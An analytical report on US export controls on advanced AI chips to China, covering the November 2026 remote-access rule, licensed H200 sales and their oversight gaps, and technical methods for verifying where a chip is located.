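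- If Megaspeed had no such parent and rented the chips to Chinese customers, the rental itself was generally lawful before the new rule.

An inspector could investigate the first possibility by looking for the chips. The second calls for ownership records, and the third for customer accounts.

The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after acknowledging a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (November 2026) reported that Nvidia had reinstated him. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026) reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That statement does not establish what Megaspeed or its customers did.

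*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the remote-access rule the first policy response to the scandal. However, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described officials completing a rule that the industry had expected for some time, so the scandal may explain the rule's timing better than its content.

### Chinese subsidiaries outside China

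In November 2023, BIS began requiring a license for advanced chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer was in another country. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement for the most powerful chips into its worldwide licensing system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, exporters began asking whether the older requirement still applied.

In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, BIS explained that its decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule affected requirements based only on the destination. A Malaysian buyer with a Malaysian parent could still receive chips without a license if nothing else about the sale required one. The same sale to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license, which BIS would normally refuse under the policy set out in the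 Federal Register (2026) that January.

The guidance did not require genuine data center operators to stop using or servicing chips they already had, if they otherwise followed the rules. This avoided sudden shutdowns at data centers whose owners had misunderstood the law, but it also left in place chips that BIS might not have licensed. BIS reserved the right to change this policy.

The guidance applied to the buyer of the chips, so it did not prevent a Malaysian-owned data center from renting them to a Chinese company. A subsidiary that could not get a license for 800 H200s could instead rent that many from a nearby operator.

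### How the November 2026 rule works

The remote-access rule closes much of this gap without treating every rental as an export. Under the rule, anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring controlled chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China. The rule applies to data centers worldwide, including those in allied countries.

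Computing power becomes significant when it exceeds 12 million TPP. For H200s, the calculation is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data center can therefore supply up to 757 H200s to such customers and stay below the threshold. With faster chips, it takes fewer to exceed the threshold, for example 572 at 21,000 TPP each.

A customer with 757 H200s, which is below the threshold, could perform at most about 2.4 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations in a year, because each chip peaks at 989.5 trillion per second. The Diffusion Rule's control on AI models began at 10²⁶ training operations, which would take these chips more than four years at their theoretical peak, or about half that time with 8-bit operations. The threshold therefore makes it hard to train a very large model at one site without a license, but it leaves plenty of capacity for running existing models or training smaller ones.

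The threshold is based on capacity, regardless of how long a customer uses it. A company that rents 700 H200s for a year stays below the threshold and gets far more computing done than one that rents 800 for a day.

#### Linked data centers

An operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up the capacity of "linked" data centers, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data over a network so that they work as one.

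Suppose an operator rents 500 H200s to Chinese companies in Malaysia and another 500 in Singapore. Each site supplies about 7.9 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the total is about 15.8 million and the control applies. If they operate separately, neither is large enough for the control to apply.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a customer is dividing a large job between data centers, because ordinary cloud providers use the same connections for backup and maintenance. An official would need to examine network records and the software that assigns work. Moving data between distant sites slows some kinds of training, so separate clusters are less useful than one large cluster with the same number of chips.

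A Chinese company could also rent 700 H200s from each of three unrelated operators. Each operator might know its customer well without knowing that the customer was using 2,100 chips in total. Unless the sites were linked, none of them would appear to cross the threshold. Regulators could look for this pattern by combining customer records from several companies, but every operator would then have to report even customers below the threshold.

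#### Later changes of use

An operator's customers can change after the chips arrive. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 800 H200s to serve local banks and hospitals. A year later, it rents 96 of its 100 servers, or 768 chips, to a Chinese internet company. The rule also covers this change, so the operator may need a license even though the original sale was lawful.

The obligation also applies to later owners of the chips, so someone who buys the data center is bound by it even if the previous owner handled the American export papers. The control still applies if a manufacturer has built the American chips into a foreign server, however small their share of the server's value.

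This gives BIS authority over later misuse, which the original license review could not predict, but BIS still has to find out when the misuse begins. The manufacturer may have had no contact with the operator since delivery, and an end-use check would catch the misuse only if done after the new customer arrived. The operator is usually the first to know, but may lose a valuable contract by asking for permission.

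#### Ninety days for existing services

Data centers already supplying more than the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Public comments on the rule close on January 19, so operators may have to prepare applications before they know whether BIS will change it.

An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company that plans to keep buying American chips, but less so to one that already has all it needs, although even that company will want spare parts and replacements. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects "contestable", so operators may dispute whether their existing services were ever unlawful.

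The rule's origin could complicate its enforcement, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now has to answer operators' questions about wording that its staff did not draft. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

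China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures within days, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). If Beijing barred Chinese companies from telling foreign cloud providers who owns them or how they use computing power, operators would find it much harder to comply with the American rule. They might have to turn away customers whose business was permitted.

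### Five countries and an American exemption

The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS restored the earlier requirements for other groups of countries at the same time.

The new requirement for the five countries excludes qualifying recipients and end users with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. Exporters don't need a license for these transactions but have to report them to BIS. Gayed describes this as a carve-out for American hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies.

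The new exclusion works as a white list by nationality, because its main test is where the company or its parent has its headquarters. To qualify for the 2024 data center status, an operator had to disclose its customers and security arrangements. Under the exclusion, an American-owned data center in Malaysia can receive H200s without a license, while a Malaysian-owned competitor needs one even if it keeps better records and serves only local hospitals.

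There are reasons to treat American and foreign operators differently. American authorities can demand records from a parent company in the United States and prosecute its managers. A large American cloud provider would also lose a lot if BIS restricted its supply of chips. A foreign operator may keep its records and assets beyond the reach of American courts.

But nationality is a poor substitute for checking conduct. The Super Micro indictment alleges that a senior executive of an American company helped smuggle servers, and a dishonest employee at an American data center could similarly help a forbidden customer. The exclusion could also encourage foreign buyers to have an American company hold the chips for them. BIS would learn from exporters' reports where the chips had gone, but not necessarily who was renting them.

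The exclusion removes the license requirement based on the five destinations, but American operators still have to watch their Chinese customers because a separate control on remote access applies worldwide. An American data center in Malaysia that rents 758 H200s to Chinese companies can still trigger that control.

### What screening can establish about ownership

Cloud providers have to identify their customers to know which ones are near the threshold. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks usually begin with the customer's registration papers, address and payment details. The provider can compare these with public company registers and sanctions lists, then trace the customer's ownership up to its ultimate parent company.

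This works well for a Chinese company that rents chips under its own name. It is much less reliable when the customer is a new Singaporean company owned by a company in a jurisdiction that keeps shareholders secret. The provider can ask for the missing names, but it may be unable to find out whether the named owner is acting for someone else. If the customer refuses to answer, the provider knows only that its file is incomplete.

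Control can also exist without majority ownership. A Chinese investor might own 30 percent of a company and supply most of its money and staff without being its ultimate parent. The guidelines for the data center status addressed this by requiring operators to report much smaller Chinese stakes in their own business. An operator listed on a stock exchange in a favored country was exempt from reporting only stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. Applying such a test to every cloud customer would produce better information, but also a huge amount of paperwork.

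Suppose a provider has 1,000 business customers, 20 of which are hiding a Chinese parent. Its checks detect 80 percent of these and wrongly flag 5 percent of the other 980. The provider will flag 65 customers, 16 correctly and 49 wrongly. Four customers with hidden Chinese parents will pass. If each of them rents 190 H200s, they will together exceed the threshold without the provider knowing.

These rates are invented, but they show why checking only the biggest accounts is not enough. The threshold applies to the data center's combined service to the covered companies, so a provider could cross it without having any unusually large Chinese customer. For example, forty Chinese companies with 19 H200s each would use 760 chips.

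Resellers make remote customers harder to check. A reseller may rent 800 chips and divide them among companies unknown to the data center provider. The provider can require the reseller to identify those companies and can end the contract if the reseller refuses, but the provider is then relying on the reseller's screening. Log-in records may reveal users in China, although a Chinese company can route its traffic through another country or employ staff in Singapore. An employee logging in from Shanghai may also work for a German company that the rule does not target.

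Repeated checks help because ownership and users change. A provider can ask for new documents when a customer greatly increases its use, starts paying from another company's account or changes its directors. These changes don't prove deception, since a fast-growing startup may do all three after raising money.

### What screening can establish about purpose

A provider can normally measure how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between the chips. Hundreds of chips working together continuously for several weeks suggest a large training job. Short bursts in response to outside requests are more typical of a model serving users.

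Such patterns narrow the possible uses but do not establish the actual one. Training a model to recommend videos can look much like training one to identify military targets, so no one can tell from the measurements alone whether a customer qualifies for the November rule's exception for commercial recommender systems.

The cloud provider could ask for a description of the software and compare it with the measured use. Even if the customer let the provider inspect the code and data, the provider might misunderstand an unfamiliar model, and the customer could change the program afterwards. Continuous monitoring would reduce that risk, but it would give the provider, and perhaps the US government, a detailed view of the customer's business.

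BIS's Diffusion Rule told cloud providers to be suspicious if a customer with a parent company outside the favored countries wanted to train one of the most advanced closed models. BIS advised the provider to ask whether the customer intended to export the finished model, and then to apply for a license or tell the customer to do so.

The November 2026 rule removed the underlying control on those models. BIS can now restrict a Chinese company's access to a large cluster, but the removed control no longer stops another customer from training a model there and sending the finished file to China.

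## Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China

President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the conditions in a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. The rule gave Chinese companies a way to buy the chip and run it in China. The remote-access rule, which restricts what they can rent abroad, followed in November 2026. Nvidia released the H200 in 2023, and its main Blackwell chips are a generation newer. But the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could sell to China, according to Reuters.

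### What an exporter has to certify

To get case-by-case review, an exporter must certify nine things to BIS, either in its license application or before the chips leave the country. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a license if the exporter doesn't provide these certifications. The table groups them by subject.

| Condition | Who supplies the evidence | Who checks it before export |
|---|---|---|
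| Performance below set limits | Exporter | An independent American laboratory |
| Enough supply for American customers | Exporter, from its orders and production data | BIS |
| Exports to China no more than half of American sales | Exporter, from its shipping records | BIS |
| No military, weapons or blacklisted users | Exporter | BIS and the other reviewing agencies |
| Customer screening and a secure site | Chinese buyer, through the exporter | BIS and the other reviewing agencies |
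| List of remote users | Chinese buyer or another party to the sale, through the exporter | BIS and the other reviewing agencies |
| Limits on sharing models trained on the chips | Chinese buyer, through the exporter | BIS and the other reviewing agencies |

The rule does not require anyone to check these things again after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will "routinely confirm" relevant certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, which could include an end-use check, and it can add duties to a particular license. But the rule itself requires no regular reports from the buyer. In 2024, BIS required a report every six months from data centers that wanted a place on its white list, even though they were in countries it trusted more than China.

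BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. Such estimates are a legal formality, but 17 minutes is too short to collect a Chinese cloud company's customer list.

### Testing the chip

Besides the limit of 21,000 on total processing performance (TPP), which the H200 meets easily, the rule requires a chip's memory bandwidth to be under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's is 4,800. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory, and it matters because a fast chip often has to wait for data when it runs a large model. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 by AMD's published figures, so BIS seems to have set both limits just above that chip's specifications.

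Before each shipment, a laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial stake in the sale, must confirm these figures by testing a sample of chips that it selects. This is the only condition that requires an outsider to measure something. It prevents an exporter from quietly shipping a faster version, but it provides no information about the buyer. BIS did not ask the laboratory to record every serial number, though that would have given inspectors an inventory that did not come from the buyer.

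The test also explains why these chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, have to cross the Pacific twice. The easier review covers only exports from the United States, so the chips must go there before they go to China. The US government collects its 25 percent share on the way, as a tariff, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026).

### Protecting American supply

The next two conditions have little to do with who uses the chips. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. BIS can check the first claim against the exporter's order book. The second depends on what a foundry would have made instead, which is much harder to establish.

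Quartz reported in January 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for that year, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock and had asked TSMC about making more. TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips with closely related technology, so a large extra run for China could displace newer chips meant for Americans.

The volume cap limits exports of a model to China and Macau to half of what American customers have received since that model's launch. If American customers have received 1 million H200s, up to 500,000 can go to China and Macau. The cap is measured in shipments in BIS's introduction to the rule and in total processing performance (TPP) in the legal text, but for a single model the two give the same limit. The cap also rules out exports of a chip designed only for China, since a model with no American sales would have an allowance of zero.

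### What the buyer promises

The exporter has to confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List. Military users and listed companies may not have remote access to the chips either. Nvidia can search the lists and question its customer, but it cannot see what a Chinese data center is running, so its confirmation relies mostly on what the customer tells it.

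The buyer describes its procedures for screening customers, and the exporter gives that description to BIS. The exporter must also list the intended remote users that are located in, or have a parent company in, China or seven other countries, including Russia and Iran. The list might be empty for a bank that plans to use its own servers. For Alibaba or Tencent, which rent computing power to businesses all over China, it could be enormous and would go out of date within days, but the rule does not require the buyer to update it.

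One condition goes further than anything in the November 2026 rule. Unless BIS agrees, a buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers that make up the finished model) to anyone not disclosed in the license. This covers a company that trains a model for civil purposes and later gives the army a copy. But weights don't carry a record of which chips produced them, so a company with several kinds of chip can say it used the others. The condition is also hard to reconcile with the Chinese practice of publishing weights for anyone to download. On a plain reading, a cloud company that trained such a model on licensed H200s would break the condition by publishing it, although BIS did not address this in the rule.

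The easier review applies only to chips that stay in China or Macau. If Alibaba wanted the same H200s for a data center in Malaysia, BIS would still presume that it should refuse the license. BIS thus relaxed its policy where it has the most trouble checking, since American officers can generally inspect goods for much longer in other countries than in China.

### What BIS approved

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the export-control law to publish licensing records that BIS normally keeps secret. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the law's history.

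Records released by a House panel and dated May 11 show that BIS had approved 21 applications to sell 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China since December 2025, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). That was about a quarter of the 3,444,160 chips companies had asked to sell. EconoTimes gives the allocations for the best-known buyers.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
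|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, including a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Tencent, including a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | 4,000 |
| Remaining approvals | | | 307,868 |

The figure of 75,000 recurs because American licensing terms capped each approved company at that number, as Quartz (2026) reported in May, citing Reuters. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent each got twice as many by buying from both Nvidia and AMD, with a subsidiary as the customer for the AMD chips. The limit therefore seems to have applied to each named buyer rather than to the whole corporate group.

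The cap cut some requests sharply. Nvidia had applied in December 2025 to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. But 75,000 H200s still have a combined TPP of almost 1.2 billion, more than the AI Diffusion Rule's basic three-year allocation for a country such as Malaysia.

The volume cap makes the original requests look unrealistic. To export all 3.4 million chips, Nvidia and AMD would have had to sell nearly 6.9 million of the same two models in the United States. Some applications may have overlapped, for instance if two suppliers hoped to serve the same customer. Exporting the 879,868 approved chips would require American sales of about 1.76 million.

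Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Selling to a listed company does not automatically breach the ban on military users, because the rule uses BIS's own, separate definition of a military user. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that some of the approved buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had cleared them. The overlap shows that two departments judged the same companies differently, but it does not show that any of the four intended to give its chips to the army.

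Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sometimes told staff to approve a sale over the objections of other departments, according to two of the people who told The Information that he had hurried the approvals (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). The sources are anonymous, and a senior official may have good reasons to overrule a colleague. But because no check is required after delivery, the review by several agencies is the system's main protection, and hurrying the review weakens that protection considerably.

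The Commerce Department responded to the House disclosure by citing the rule's "significant additional national security-related requirements". Nvidia said its licenses came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and AMD said it complied with American law.

### Approved companies with empty offices

New York Times reporters made the kind of site visits that a pre-license check is supposed to include. New Matrix, a company that BIS had cleared to build H200s into servers, gave an address in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a Turkish edition of the Times investigation, describes an empty gray shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company, and the park's managers had no record of it.

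New Matrix was 17 months old. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, two of its main owners also appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for firms linked to Wise Road. New Matrix did not reply to the reporters.

In September the Times had found an apparently unused office at the address of Maginfra, another approved company. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List. The Times also reported that two more approved companies, Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, had ownership ties to suppliers of the Chinese military.

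An empty registered office is fairly weak evidence, because companies often register at one address and work at another. Shared shareholders do not prove control either. These findings come from journalists, and no government has accused New Matrix or Maginfra of diverting chips. But an officer could have asked to see the company's workshop before BIS approved the license, and a legitimate company could have cleared up the doubt by showing it.

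The rule requires the final buyer of the chips to describe its security and customer screening, but not a company that only assembles the servers, which mainly has to stay off the relevant blacklists. This leaves a gap, because an assembler handles the chips before the buyer receives them and could divert them or help disguise the loss. When BIS approved New Matrix, it had also already suspended its restrictions on unlisted affiliates of blacklisted companies, so even a proven ownership link might not have blocked the sale.

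House investigators noticed that New Matrix, Maginfra and Aivres Systems appeared on several Nvidia applications, and the committee described such companies as possible smuggling fronts, J News Network reports. Liza Tobin, a former China policy director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was doing enough to ensure that buyers followed the license terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

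BIS told the Times that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks, and that it had imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. The penalties and hiring show that BIS takes enforcement seriously in general, but they do not explain how New Matrix passed its review.

BIS had cleared around ten Chinese buyers by May and roughly two dozen companies by November, counting those that only handle the chips. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, it added a unit of ZTE in July. ZTE, a telecommunications company, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American equipment to Iran. When BIS chose its first validated end users, it treated a clean record as one of the main reasons to trust them.

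### Beijing's own list of buyers

Even with an American license, H200s can enter China only if the Chinese government approves the importer, which in effect creates a second white list with different aims. The United States wants to keep the chips from the Chinese military, while Beijing wants its companies to have enough computing power without becoming dependent on an American supplier, and wants to leave a market for Chinese chipmakers.

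The first Chinese approvals came in January 2026, while Nvidia's chief executive was visiting the country. They covered about 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit*. The Chinese government did not publish its criteria, so other companies could not tell whether they would qualify. The approvals did not lead to quick deliveries.

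By July, Chinese AI companies were short of chips, and Chinese officials planned to let some of the largest buy a small number of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to Liu's *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia*. The officials wanted companies to train models on the H200s and run them on Chinese processors. This makes commercial sense because the American chips have their greatest advantage in training, but it also puts those chips to the use that worries American officials most.

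In August, China was issuing import licenses case by case. Each company had to keep outside the mainland most of the chips that its American licenses allowed, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. James puts the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, while other reports and the House records give 75,000. In practice, these chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them all, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

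Appearing on both lists gives the United States little extra reason to trust a buyer, since Beijing does not screen out companies for helping the Chinese army. China's import licenses should at least create a record of how many chips each buyer received. BIS could compare that record with the exporters' figures if China agreed to share it.

### How many chips arrived

Almost no H200s went to China in the first half of 2026. A Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none there by February 24, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Brookings notes that it had still sold none by mid-May. In July, Kessler testified that shipments to the mainland and Hong Kong had begun but that the quantity was "very small", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

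The best later figures come from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story of November 6. One person told Reuters that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. If "several" means three to six, the mainland received 30,000 to 60,000 chips through this channel, or 3 to 7 percent of what BIS had approved by May. Others said small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes.

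Two people said that a much larger number of H200s, about 600,000, were in storage in nearby Hong Kong. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips that Nvidia had sent there under license already counted as exports to China. If both Kessler and these sources were right, most of the stock arrived between mid-July and early November.

The estimate of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with the House records. At least 300,000 of the approved chips were AMD's, so no more than about 580,000 H200s had been approved by May 11. The two may not conflict, because BIS approved other buyers later and the estimate is a rough one from anonymous sources. Even so, someone should be able to say which license covers each chip in those warehouses.

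The delay could also use up the 180 days that China allows for inspections. If that limit applies here, a chip that left the United States on September 1, 2026 could not be inspected after February 28, 2027, possibly before its buyer had switched it on.

In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped selling licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. So for now, the trial is limited to the stock in Hong Kong and the chips already on the mainland.

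Too few H200s have been delivered to judge whether buyers obey their conditions. Nobody has publicly shown that a licensed H200 went to the Chinese army, but most of the approved chips have not been delivered. The companies that did receive them are also a poor sample. They are among the largest in China, with famous brands and a strong interest in future purchases, so their compliance would be weak evidence that an unknown company like New Matrix would comply.

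The trial still provides evidence about how BIS admits buyers, because BIS made those decisions whether or not the chips shipped. BIS cut the requested quantities by three quarters, which suggests that the volume limits had some effect. But it also approved two companies that reporters could not find at their addresses, suggesting that its identity checks were weak.

BIS could still learn more by inspecting the chips that arrived. If three companies had 10,000 chips each, checking a random sample of about 300 at each company would probably reveal a loss of 1 percent at any of them. The work would take one officer about two weeks, if the Chinese ministry agreed to the visits and the chips were still within the 180 days.

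### The argument over military use

Kessler told Congress that the number of chips delivered was "trivial". That was true in July, mainly because Beijing was withholding its approval. The United States had already licensed the sale of almost 880,000 chips. If Beijing gave its approval, the same licenses could allow large sales without a new decision in Washington, as long as they remained valid and Nvidia was willing to ship.

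Supporters of the sales also defend the conditions. When BIS published the rule, it stressed that the Chinese buyer must have export compliance procedures and screen its customers, and that an independent laboratory must test the product, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Some go further and oppose the whole attempt to hold China back, which the Brookings article calls a "misguided effort" that could endanger the lead American companies still have in the world market. On that view, it matters less whether the conditions work, since the sales are desirable anyway.

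Critics argued against the sales at a House hearing the day before the rule took effect. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The White House's top technology adviser separately defended the decision in the administration's first public testimony on the new measures.

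In answer to the military objection, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology." An army that buys its computers from an adversary does risk losing its supply in a crisis, and it may fear hidden flaws in the hardware. But parts of the Chinese military have apparently been willing to take the risk. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that Wirescreen, a company that analyzes Chinese business records, studied six years of military procurement notices and found open attempts to obtain restricted American technology. The notices are evidence of demand, but they don't show whether sellers delivered the chips.

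Military users may not need the licensed trade. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips* found that, before any legal sale, more than 100 tenders and academic papers already showed the H200 reaching Chinese buyers through the grey market. The research organization C4ADS (2026) reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still arriving through universities and Southeast Asian traders. Defenders of licensing can reasonably ask how much a ban would achieve. The grey market also makes the conditions on licensed sales harder to enforce, because an investigator who finds an H200 in a military laboratory needs its serial number and a list to check it against to tell whether it came from a licensed shipment.

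Scarcity has also made diversion more tempting. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. At that price, an approved company with 10,000 chips in 1,250 such servers would hold goods worth about 7.5 billion yuan. Large internet companies probably need the machines too badly to sell them, but a small assembler with no data center has less reason to keep them.

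Even a buyer that never resells a chip could help the army without breaking its license, because the conditions apply only to the chips that BIS licensed. A cloud company that moves its ordinary customers onto 75,000 new H200s frees the older chips those customers were using, and it can rent these to a military laboratory. An inspector could still find every H200 in place and serving only customers on the approved list.

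## Technical proof of where a chip is

Location verification could replace some repeat inspections with technical evidence, from the chip or its server, that the chip is still where it should be. A digital signature identifies the chip that replied to a request, and the reply time limits how far the chip can be from the computer that sent the request.

### Proving which chip replied

A smuggler can copy a serial number from a label in minutes. A secret key inside the chip is much harder to copy. The manufacturer stores the key where ordinary software cannot read it and keeps a matching public key on file, next to the chip's serial number. Nvidia builds such keys into its recent data center chips, including the H200. A check then takes three steps:

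1. A verifier sends the chip a random number, called a challenge.
2. The chip combines that number with its secret key to produce a signature.
3. The verifier tests the signature with the public key, which accepts only signatures made with the matching secret key.

The number changes every time, so an old recorded reply would not work. At the imagined data center in Malaysia, a verifier could challenge all 800 H200s on the same morning instead of drawing a random sample. The signatures would also reveal whether any chips had been substituted.

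The location check depends on the chip's key staying secret, and the owner of a chip can take it apart. In October 2025, Jalen Chuang and colleagues described a related attack in *TEE.fail*. For less than $1,000, they built a device that intercepts the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and they used it to extract secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. They did not extract the key inside an Nvidia chip, but they could use the stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's security checks. If a smuggler did get a chip's key, a cheap computer in Malaysia could use it to answer the location check while the chip ran in China. Each chip has a different key, though, so moving 800 chips this way would require extracting 800 keys.

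### From delay to distance

A chip in Shenzhen can sign a challenge as well as one in Malaysia. To tell them apart, the verifier needs a reference server at a known place, which sends the challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The calculation divides the reply time by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. In ordinary optical fiber, light covers about 200,000 kilometers a second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers away. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in empty space, about 300,000 kilometers a second, because radio links and some newer fibers come close to it. The table shows the distance limit at each speed for a reference server in Singapore.

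| Round-trip time | Limit in ordinary fiber | Limit at the speed of light | Places within the stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km | Southern Malaysia and nearby Indonesian islands |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Also Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Bangkok |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Also Hong Kong and Shenzhen |
| 50 milliseconds | 5,000 km | 7,500 km | All of China |

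Suppose the data center is near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers from Singapore. A signal in a straight fiber would make the round trip in 3 milliseconds. But cables seldom run straight, network equipment briefly holds data, and the chip needs time to reply. If these delays add 7 milliseconds, the limit on the chip's distance from Singapore grows from 300 to 1,000 kilometers, and each further millisecond adds 100 kilometers.

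An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but not closer, because the reply cannot travel faster than light. A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is about 2,000 kilometers away. It does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because the chip could also be in Jakarta. More reference servers narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of every server that gets a quick reply. The method cannot give an exact address, because placing a chip within 1 kilometer would require a round trip of 10 millionths of a second, and the equipment along the way usually adds more delay than that.

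A chip can take longer to sign a reply than the signal takes to travel. Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a solution in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993). The chip first commits to a series of secret random bits. The server then sends one bit at a time, and the chip returns each one combined with one of its secret bits, which takes almost no time. The chip signs the whole exchange only after the last bit. An accomplice near the server could answer in time for a distant chip only by guessing, with even odds on each bit. The chance of guessing correctly in all of 20 rounds is about one in a million.

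For *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (2018), Zachary Weinberg and colleagues ran a large test of delay measurements on the internet. They timed replies from 2,269 proxy servers, which people use to appear to be in another country. About a third were definitely not in the country advertised by the seven companies that ran them, and another third might not have been. The servers had no secret keys, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would resist a determined cheat. But the method worked as the physics suggests, exposing many false claims and leaving many others unresolved.

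Location evidence would be most useful for chips that are supposed to stay out of China. It would be much less useful for the H200s that BIS licensed to buyers in China, because the reply times might barely change if a company in Shanghai passed its chips to a military laboratory across the city.

A chip also has to be switched on and connected before it can reply. The roughly 600,000 H200s that Reuters' sources said were in Hong Kong warehouses would not reply, nor would a broken chip or one in a smuggler's crate. If 100,000 chips replied once an hour, the verifier would receive about 28 signatures a second, which one ordinary server could check. Investigating the chips that did not reply would cost much more. If 1 percent did not reply, somebody would have to account for 1,000 chips.

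### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" based outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are young cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia describes the software as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The company introduced it in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data center chips. That is a small share of the world's chips, since Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock alone in January 2026.

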